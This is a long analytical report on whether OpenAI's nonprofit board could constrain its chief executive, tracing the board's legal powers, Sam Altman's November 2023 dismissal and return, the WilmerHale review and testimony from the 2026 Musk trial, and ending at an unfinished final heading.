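# Can a nonprofit board's power to fire the CEO constrain a frontier AI lab?

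## The board's legal powers before November 2023

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is one of the few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started it as a nonprofit in 2015. When it took on investors in 2019, the nonprofit's board stayed in charge and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who was back in the job within five days.

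This report uses "removal power" to mean a board's legal right to dismiss the chief executive, or a controlling body's legal right to dismiss the directors who can do so. OpenAI's founders hoped that giving this power to people with no duty to investors would keep a lab to its mission when financial incentives conflicted with it. The power's effect depended first on what authority the governing documents gave the board.

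### What a board does, and for whom

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* governs OpenAI and most large American companies. Under this law, a board of directors manages a corporation's affairs or directs the people who do. In practice, the board picks the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and replaces the chief executive when it loses confidence in them. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director without giving a reason.

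A nonprofit has no shareholders. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from December 2015, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) filed with California's attorney general, rules out capital stock and commits the organisation's property irrevocably to its charitable purposes. Directors still owe legal duties, but they owe them to the nonprofit in light of those purposes, as the nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles, describes the duty more broadly: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) compared that line with OpenAI's own acknowledgement that its directors had the ordinary duties of a nonprofit board. Only the ordinary duties have legal force. Humanity cannot sue a director, but state attorneys general can enforce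 the duty to a charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, put this safeguard near the top of its list.

An OpenAI director who let investors' returns settle a question would have been failing at the job, whereas a director of an ordinary company would have been doing roughly what the job requires. OpenAI came to see this as a defect, complaining in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

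OpenAI's founders wanted a nonprofit in control because they believed the public would suffer if a profit-driven company developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Nonprofits also own Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex, as Eldar and Orberg (2025) note in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*. OpenAI was more unusual because it needed enormous sums from outsiders but gave them no say.

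### From the nonprofit down to the company

By 2017 OpenAI's founders doubted that donations would ever cover the cost of building AGI, according to a court filing by Musk that OpenAI quotes in *The truth Elon left out*. In March 2019 OpenAI responded by announcing a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to staff (OpenAI, 2019).

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which limited partners put in money and share the returns while a general partner runs the business. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a small managing entity that the nonprofit owned and controlled. This gave the nonprofit control of the company without a large stake. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's share of the equity, based on 2023 reporting, at only about 2%, plus a right to all profits above the investors' caps.

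Later deals added layers to the company's structure. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a structure with the nonprofit's board at the top and OpenAI GP LLC beneath it. Below them were a holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and then OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft had its interest. The board still exercised its authority through one managing entity, which it did not share with any investor.

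Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on the board. Its largest investment, in January 2023, gave it a right to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had its money back up to a set limit, according to people familiar with the deal cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023). A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI". OpenAI's website had called Microsoft a minority owner until an update removed the description, Windows Central's *OpenAI sneaks out website update, no longer lists Microsoft as minority owner* reported. Whether Microsoft was called an owner mattered to competition regulators but did not affect control of the board, because under the bylaws only the nonprofit's "members" could elect and remove directors, and the members were the directors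 themselves. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Tiger Global were in the same position.

Employees had no vote either. They held their interests through companies including Aestas, whose *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (April 2023) opens with a warning that the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that there may never be a profit. Holders could not sell or withdraw without the company's consent. They did have a claim on a business worth $80 billion to $90 billion, by the figures Aprill and colleagues cite.

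The 2019 announcement also limited financial conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman held no equity, and according to Fortune (2023), this weakened his position with the board.

### The profit cap

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times the amount they invested. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap would apply only after returns reached $1 billion. If that investment returned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

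OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. The 100-fold cap applied to the first round of investors. OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of that round, so Microsoft's cap was not necessarily 100-fold.

OpenAI advertised both the cap on investors' returns and the board's removal power as protections for the mission, but the cap gave the board no authority over anyone. It limited investors' gains only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable enterprises in history. A first-round investor who had made twenty times the original stake was still below the cap and wanted the company to grow as much as any shareholder would.

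### How the board could dismiss its chief executive

The bylaws in the California filing took effect in January 2016. They made the president the chief executive, "subject to control of the Board". The board could remove any officer with or without cause, and without anyone else's approval, subject to any rights the officer had under an employment contract.

The board could dismiss an officer at a meeting or by written consent, which means signing a document without holding a meeting. Any two directors could call a meeting, but every director had to get 48 hours' notice by phone or electronic message. The bylaws required the notice to give the date, place and time, but not the purpose. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and a majority of those present could approve the dismissal. Written consent had to be unanimous. Because Altman was a director, dismissing him this way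 would have required his own signature.

Removing a *director* was much quicker. Directors did this in their other capacity, as members, and a bare majority of members could remove any director by written consent, without a meeting, prior notice or stated cause. The rule follows a standard provision of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2021).

Together, the two rules allowed directors to dismiss Altman without warning. Four of the six directors could sign a consent removing Altman and one other director from the board. The remaining four, now the entire board, could then unanimously sign a second document dismissing Altman as chief executive. This is a reading of what the text permitted, not a record of what the directors did.

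The bylaws limit the board to seven directors, but eight were serving in March 2019, so the members had presumably amended them by then and may have changed other clauses too. The simple-majority rule seems to have survived. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in 2026, described it as the rule in force before OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The certificate of incorporation states that the corporation "shall not have any members", but the bylaws adopted a month later give its members the power to remove directors.

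### From nine directors to six

The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, going by the membership dates in Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Three were OpenAI executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and six were outsiders (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, the board had three executives and three outsiders when it fired Altman.

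The departures reduced the majority needed to remove Altman from five of nine directors to four of six, but in arithmetic terms they made him, if anything, harder to remove. The six outsiders on the nine-member board could have removed him without any executive's vote, even if one of them dissented. After the departures, the three remaining outsiders needed a fourth vote from Brockman or Sutskever, assuming Altman would not vote for his own removal. Excluding Altman, the requirement rose from five of the other eight directors to four of the other five.

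Whether removal became easier in fact depends on how Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have voted, and no bylaw can settle that.

The even split was also unstable, because the rules that let a majority remove the chief executive would also let a majority of his allies reshape the board. Willison (2023) reproduces a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that if Toner had left, Altman could have used his temporary majority to appoint new directors and make that majority permanent. Altman would have had this majority if Brockman and Sutskever stayed loyal, since the three of them would have outvoted D'Angelo and McCauley by three to two. But three of six votes were not enough to remove Toner, so Altman would have needed a fourth vote or a resignation.

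Altman publicly presented the board's power to remove him as a reason for reassurance. At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco, which Robison (2023) dates to 22 June 2023, he was asked whether the world should trust him. In remarks printed by Fast Company Middle East, he answered that it shouldn't, because no one person should have that trust, and that he had no super-voting shares. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important." Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar argument on 10 November, when he asked an audience in Paris whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company controlled by one man. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* cited Smith's remark after the board fired Altman a week later.

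### What a removal power needs in order to constrain anyone

Altman's statement was legally accurate. But the power to fire a chief executive changes how that person behaves only if four conditions are met. The directors must learn what the chief executive is doing, they must be able to assemble the votes, and the dismissal must hold once they announce it. The threat must also stay believable afterwards, because the power affects behavior mostly in the years when nobody uses it, through what the chief executive expects would happen.

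OpenAI's documents were strongest on the voting rules for dismissing the CEO. No investor could block a dismissal, and the directors did not have to prove anything to a court or a shareholder meeting first. But the bylaws left the board's makeup open, with no minimum number of outside directors and no deadline for filling an empty seat. The 2019 limit applied only to directors with financial stakes, so it did not cover an executive without one. The number of outside directors could therefore fall from six to three without breaking any rule.

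The governing documents let every director examine the books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the role, but a director had to know that a record existed before asking to see it. The board could also order reports from management, though the bylaws required only one board meeting a year, and the chief executive presided over meetings. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report, but that protection doesn't help them discover that they have been misled. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors who testified in 2026 gave Altman's "resistance to board oversight" as one of their reasons for removing him.

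The documents could do little to ensure that a dismissal would hold. They prevented investors from voting the directors out in response, but they could not make anyone keep working at OpenAI or keep supplying it. Microsoft provided the computing on which OpenAI's systems ran, and Confino called the possibility of withholding it a bigger "trump card" than pulling funds. Fortune (2023) reported the columnist Matt Levine's argument that Microsoft's billions had in effect given it implicit control. On the morning of 17 November the directors could and did act without Microsoft's consent, so the argument overstates Microsoft's control at that point, but it is a fair warning about the days after. Employees had accepted in writing that the mission came before their stakes, but they could leave for a competitor without breaching that agreement. According to Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the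 Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs*, the directors did not anticipate how much power a threat to leave would carry.

Nothing in the governing documents kept the threat of dismissal credible after the board first used it. The board would still have the power to remove officers after a failed dismissal, but directors chose their own successors and could resign at any time, including under pressure. If the directors who had used the power left as a condition of a settlement, no outside body would choose their replacements, and the bylaws did not prevent the dismissed chief executive from influencing the choice.

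## What happened when the board used its power

On 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They were four of the six directors, enough to dismiss him. They told Altman on a video call the next day, a Friday. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call (MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*).

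Many of the private messages and conversations from the days that followed became public only through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and ended in a verdict for OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

### Friday and Saturday

OpenAI (2023) publicly gave one reason for the dismissal: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work. The board expected "a seamless transition" while it searched for a permanent chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and his board seat but was supposed to stay at the company and report to Murati. Microsoft said the same day that it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023). For a few hours, the dismissal went roughly as the governing documents implied it would.

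Then Brockman quit. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor also left that day. By Friday night Altman and Brockman were sketching out a new company and discussing which colleagues to bring, and by Saturday they were pitching it to investors, according to press reports collected by Fortune (2023). According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors heard the two men were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

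On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or anything to do with finances, business, safety or security. He blamed a breakdown in communication. He had ruled out the explanations that employees might most readily have accepted, and the board did not offer them another.

Talks about Altman's return began the same day. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and take him back, then let a deadline pass without doing either. Altman thought they had been willing to reinstate him. In a text to Murati that Field quotes, he asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

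The directors also looked for a way to run OpenAI without Altman. They discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees, which would have given the board a chief executive and researchers who did not depend on Altman. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, cited a person with direct knowledge who said the approach was part of an effort to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take Altman's job. Amodei quickly declined. Sutskever testified in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders were excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles, and that the other directors liked the idea far more than he did. Toner publicly disputed his account, as Marketing AI Institute reported, and it remains unclear who first proposed the merger. But the board did consider it. Toner testified that it was "an option worth considering among our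 set of difficult options", as Field and Lopatto reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*.

### Sunday and Monday

Altman returned to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. The company's senior executives wanted the directors to resign in favour of a new board. Altman wrote in texts that D'Angelo was trying to find an arrangement the other directors would accept, but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo his version would not work.

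The board stood by the dismissal in a statement and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Overnight, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research subsidiary and promised to take any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday morning employees published a letter telling the directors to resign and to reinstate Altman and Brockman, and warning that the signatories might otherwise leave for Microsoft. They also wrote that OpenAI's leadership had already suggested the board step down, in a passage reprinted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Early in the day Tech Monitor counted 505 signatures from a staff it put at 700. By evening 747 out of 770 had signed, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm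 in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Other counts are 745 and more than 750, but on any of these later figures nearly everyone had signed.

Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed the letter and apologised in public. The other three directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were still willing to test whether the staff would quit, according to a person who The Irish Times said had direct knowledge of the negotiations.

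The directors could not count on Shear, their new chief executive, either. He promised to investigate how they had handled Altman's dismissal, which PYMNTS quoted him as writing "has seriously damaged our trust". He later threatened to resign unless they could show him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

### The settlement

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Brockman also returned to the company. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the remaining seat (Axios, *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO*, 2023).

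As concessions, Altman agreed that neither he nor Brockman would sit on the new board at first, and he accepted an independent investigation into the events behind his dismissal. The three directors' main task was to appoint a larger board of up to nine people. *Sam Altman to return as CEO of OpenAI* reports that Altman and Microsoft each wanted a seat on that larger board.

Altman and Taylor set out the final arrangements in messages to staff on 29 November. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and a board committee would oversee the investigation. Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor had come back. Altman told staff that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

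### How people without a vote reversed the decision

Employees, Microsoft and the investors each controlled something OpenAI needed in order to carry on.

The employees could put pressure on the board by threatening to leave. Axios reported that the directors had expected Altman to campaign for his return but had not foreseen how many of the staff would back him. A company that can replace a few researchers who resign in protest still cannot replace almost its entire workforce in a week, particularly when, as an investor told The Irish Times, rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

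Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which would let employees sell shares to a buyer at a set price. Thrive Capital, an existing investor, was leading the offer at a valuation of about $86 billion. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, put the valuation at $90 billion in an interview with the podcast network TWiT. Hagey said employees revolted because they stood to make millions of dollars each and thought their equity would be worthless without Altman, who handled the relationships with investors.

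It is hard to say how much the share sale influenced the employees who signed the letter. They complained about the board's competence and the damage to the mission, and they could have been sincere while also wanting to sell their shares. The sale also makes their threat to leave harder to interpret, because moving to Microsoft would have put it at risk just as surely as the board had. The best outcome for most shareholders on the staff was for Altman to return and for nobody to leave. Signing could help bring that about without committing them to resign. In the text published in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign". The dispute was settled before anyone could learn how many of them intended to.

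Microsoft's offer made the threat much more believable because it let employees move as a group to a company that already ran OpenAI's systems. Otherwise, they would have had to find jobs one by one or gamble on a start-up with no computing power. Murati testified that employees, not Microsoft, organised the letter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. That may well be right, but the letter's threat still depended on Microsoft's promise of jobs.

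*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nadella told the jury he had not demanded Altman's reinstatement and had wanted clarity from the board while making contingency plans to hire OpenAI's people. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called Nadella instrumental both in the reinstatement and in the choice of the new board. The two accounts are closer than they sound. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other", and during the crisis he said publicly that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Because Microsoft was content with either outcome, it did not need to make demands or cut off OpenAI's computing.

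The job offer also weakened an argument that a nonprofit board could make and an ordinary board could not, that its duty to a mission could in principle allow it to let the company fail. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, Toner replied, by Sutskever's later account, that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Murati texted Altman at the time that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of AGI. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued there under Altman and a board answerable to shareholders. The nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. On the Monday, Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the board may have made the right call but might have put the mission at risk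 by giving up control over the direction of AI.

The investors had the least direct leverage. Thrive led an effort to bring Altman back, and some venture funds were exploring legal action to pressure the board. One person at a fund told the Financial Times that a suit could come within a day, but didn't specify what kind. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly called on Shear to quit. Thrive probably had more influence as the lead buyer in the tender offer, because that role tied the money employees hoped to receive to what investors wanted.

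### No successor and no explanation

The board did control who would succeed Altman and how it publicly explained his firing, both of which might have reduced this pressure.

The board named Murati interim chief executive. She already led research, product and safety, and the directors wrote that they had "the utmost confidence" in her. They replaced her after two days, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) could not establish why. Toner's testimony suggests that Murati was unwilling to commit to the role. Murati had been a source of the complaints that led to the dismissal, but she told the directors that she did not want to stay on unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati's public support would have legitimised it, and said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail without realising that her own position would decide it.

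So the person the board was relying on to win over the staff was waiting for the board to do it. The board had nobody else ready. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, the directors approached at least four outside executives in two days: Amodei, Shear, the former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and Alex Wang of Scale AI. Only Shear accepted.

The directors explained themselves to some people. Murati texted Altman that they had walked her through "all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. On Sunday they also told staff that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. But they never published a detailed account, even after investors threatened to sue and the staff threatened to leave. Employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a vague accusation from directors most of them probably did not know well. Shear,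 whom the board had just hired, was in much the same position.

### What the board lost and what it kept

The dismissal was legally effective. Altman stopped being chief executive on 17 November, two other people held the job after him, and no court or shareholder meeting reinstated him. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The people pressing for Altman's return had to get the directors' consent. Wang reports that Sutskever voted for Altman's return. The directors who left did so under an agreement they had negotiated.

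That gave the departing directors bargaining power. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that they had not come away empty-handed, and pointed to D'Angelo's seat. Keeping Altman and Brockman off the initial board also mattered. If the old board had simply collapsed, Altman might have had much more freedom to choose the people who could dismiss him.

The directors who had voted to remove Altman lost more than they gained. He was chief executive again. The new board kept the full legal right to dismiss him, but three of the four directors who had voted to do so were gone. The fourth now served on a three-person board with two directors who had taken no part in the decision.

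### How far one case can be generalised

These five days show that employees and a commercial partner can force a board to reverse a lawful dismissal, but not how often that would happen. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive was a co-founder with almost unanimous staff support, a share sale was about to make many employees rich, and a partner was able to hire the entire staff at once. A board might have kept to its decision without much trouble if the chief executive had been less popular or if the company's main supplier had had no interest in hiring the staff.

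It is also impossible to tell whether better preparation would have made Altman's dismissal last. The directors could have secured Murati's public backing, waited until the tender offer had closed, and published their evidence on the first day. Any of these would have reduced the pressure on them. But preparation takes time and means telling more people the secret, and the dismissal needed all four directors' votes. Altman started organising less than a day after he found out. With a week's warning, he might have won over one of the four before they signed anything and so prevented the dismissal.

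## What the WilmerHale review and sworn testimony show

The agreement that brought Altman back included an independent investigation into his dismissal. The new board assigned it to a special committee led by Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Many of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The review and the testimony both provide evidence about why the directors fired Altman and whether the dismissal could have lasted if they had handled it better.

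### The review and its findings

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. It examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the old board, along with issues it identified itself. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review a few paragraphs long.

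The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. They also found that the board's statement of 17 November, which said Altman had not been consistently candid, accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. This clears the directors of inventing a pretext, but it doesn't establish that Altman misled them. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the summary did not explain where the loss of trust came from.

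According to the summary, the directors did not act out of worry about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. They thought removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns.

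WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut took this to mean that the board was entitled to fire Altman but should not have done so. The wording supports only the first half of that reading. OpenAI's bylaws let directors dismiss an officer without cause, so a dismissal could be lawful even on fairly weak grounds. Conduct would mandate removal only if it were so serious that directors would fail in their duty by keeping the person on. Between those extremes, careful boards could reach different decisions about the same chief executive. The old board could therefore lawfully remove Altman and the new board could lawfully retain him, and WilmerHale's findings don't settle which board chose better.

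The committee recommended that the full board endorse Altman's rehiring, and the board declared its full confidence in him and Brockman. Altman returned to the board, which also added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

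OpenAI also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and added board committees, including one for mission and strategy. The hotline came closest to addressing the old board's complaint, since staff could use it to report information that management had not passed on. None of these changes affected the board's right to dismiss the chief executive.

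### What OpenAI kept private

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that OpenAI had never released a written report of the investigation. Many current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked by how little the company had disclosed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the article at length and calls the investigation "mostly fake" because it concentrated on possible criminal conduct. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's summary, which described a broader look at management and governance. But without the report, outsiders can't tell how closely WilmerHale examined any particular complaint.

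Accounts also differ on who heard the findings. Altman told the two reporters he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this an "absolute, outright lie". Because that source is anonymous and Altman spoke only of what he believed, their accounts don't establish whether every new director was briefed. Those directors acquired the power to dismiss Altman, and any who missed the briefings would be supervising him without having heard the results of the most extensive inquiry into his conduct. Some board members told The New Yorker that continuing doubts about the review might create "a need for another investigation".

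Taylor and Summers had joined the board through the settlement that reinstated Altman, and a finding that he had to go would have undone that settlement. This is a reason to want the evidence published, but it doesn't show that they steered the result. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

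### The directors' reasons under oath

Toner said in video testimony that the decision had "no one single cause" (Newsday, 2026). She said the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. She also mentioned complaints from two members of his management team and "his manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

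Toner described one instance of alleged manipulation in remarks reported by Fortune (2024). In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. The directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. Within weeks, he and Toner both signed the document dismissing Altman.

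McCauley's complaints overlapped with Toner's. She described "buckets of concerns" about resistance to oversight, lies and warnings from senior leaders, as well as "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra. She had joined the board in 2018 cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist investors, but she said this depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

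The best-known example of OpenAI's leaders failing to inform the board was ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of it through social media, according to Daily Journal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

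The New Yorker also reported that, around the time Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the agreement, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that he had offered it in exchange for the job. The board, which was legally responsible for deciding whether to remove him, had not known about the agreement and was alarmed when it found out.

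### Sutskever's dossier

Sutskever supplied much of the written case against Altman. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The independent directors asked him for supporting material, and he compiled a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

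Sutskever said in his deposition that he sent the Altman memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks.

Sutskever, who supplied the fourth vote to dismiss Altman, also said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He thought that moment came in 2023, when several directors left in quick succession, and that their departures made dismissal feasible, even though they raised the share of votes needed.

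OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to show how little anyone had checked. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several people the memo named as witnesses or connected with the episodes it described. Asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He also did not recall any discussion with the other directors about approaching these people. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not retract the memo's central accusation and confirmed it again at trial.

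Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as dishonest, but their accounts aren't four independent confirmations, because the directors relied partly on Sutskever, who relied heavily on Murati. The directors' complaints about what Altman failed to tell the board are better supported, because they knew firsthand what he had and hadn't told them.

### Murati, Nadella and Altman

Murati's testimony was awkward for both Altman and the directors who fired him. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, that he was "creating chaos", and that he had sometimes deceived her. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Yet Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling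 apart".

Nadella had also wanted clarity, so the directors failed to satisfy two people whose support they needed. One of the two already knew much of the case against Altman.

Altman denied the central charge, telling the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Wang. He spoke of "misunderstandings", said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and criticised how the board handled his removal. WilmerHale's findings support that criticism, since the directors had given him no chance to respond.

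Altman's denial is compatible with part of what the directors described, because a chief executive can leave the board uninformed about a product launch without intending to conceal it. The denial is much harder to reconcile with Toner's claim that he lied to her colleagues to get rid of her. People on a call after the firing also told The New Yorker that directors had pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception. He reportedly replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying it.

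### Was the loss of trust a safety matter?

Toner did not list a dangerous model among the reasons for the firing, which fits WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety did not drive the decision. But some statements that witnesses called untrue were about safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati answered "no" when asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

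Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo. He conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed one.

The New Yorker also reported that Microsoft released an early ChatGPT model in India before finishing a mandatory safety review, and that Altman left this out of many hours of briefings to the board. McCauley heard about it only when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew of "the breach".

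Musk's lawyer asked Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depended on facts he had not established himself. The principle is still sound, because directors who cannot rely on what they hear about safety reviews cannot supervise safety, even if every model released so far has been harmless.

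Calling every breakdown in trust at an AI lab a safety problem would make the term meaningless. The New Yorker found no "smoking gun" in Sutskever's documents, and some of the allegations were ordinary office politics, such as offering two people the same job. Sutskever thought such conduct mattered for safety, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. But that is a judgement about management, and it is less persuasive than Murati's evidence about a specific review.

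WilmerHale's finding is therefore a credible explanation of what prompted the dismissal, but it understates what was at stake. OpenAI's summary treats safety and trust as separate issues, but a board that learns about safety mainly through its chief executive cannot separate them as clearly.

The trial produced no ruling on whether Altman had deceived the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had brought his claims too late. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026), the jury was to decide whether the defendants were liable and the judge would then set any remedies. Musk had asked for Altman and Brockman to lose their positions.

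### Bad execution or a bad structure

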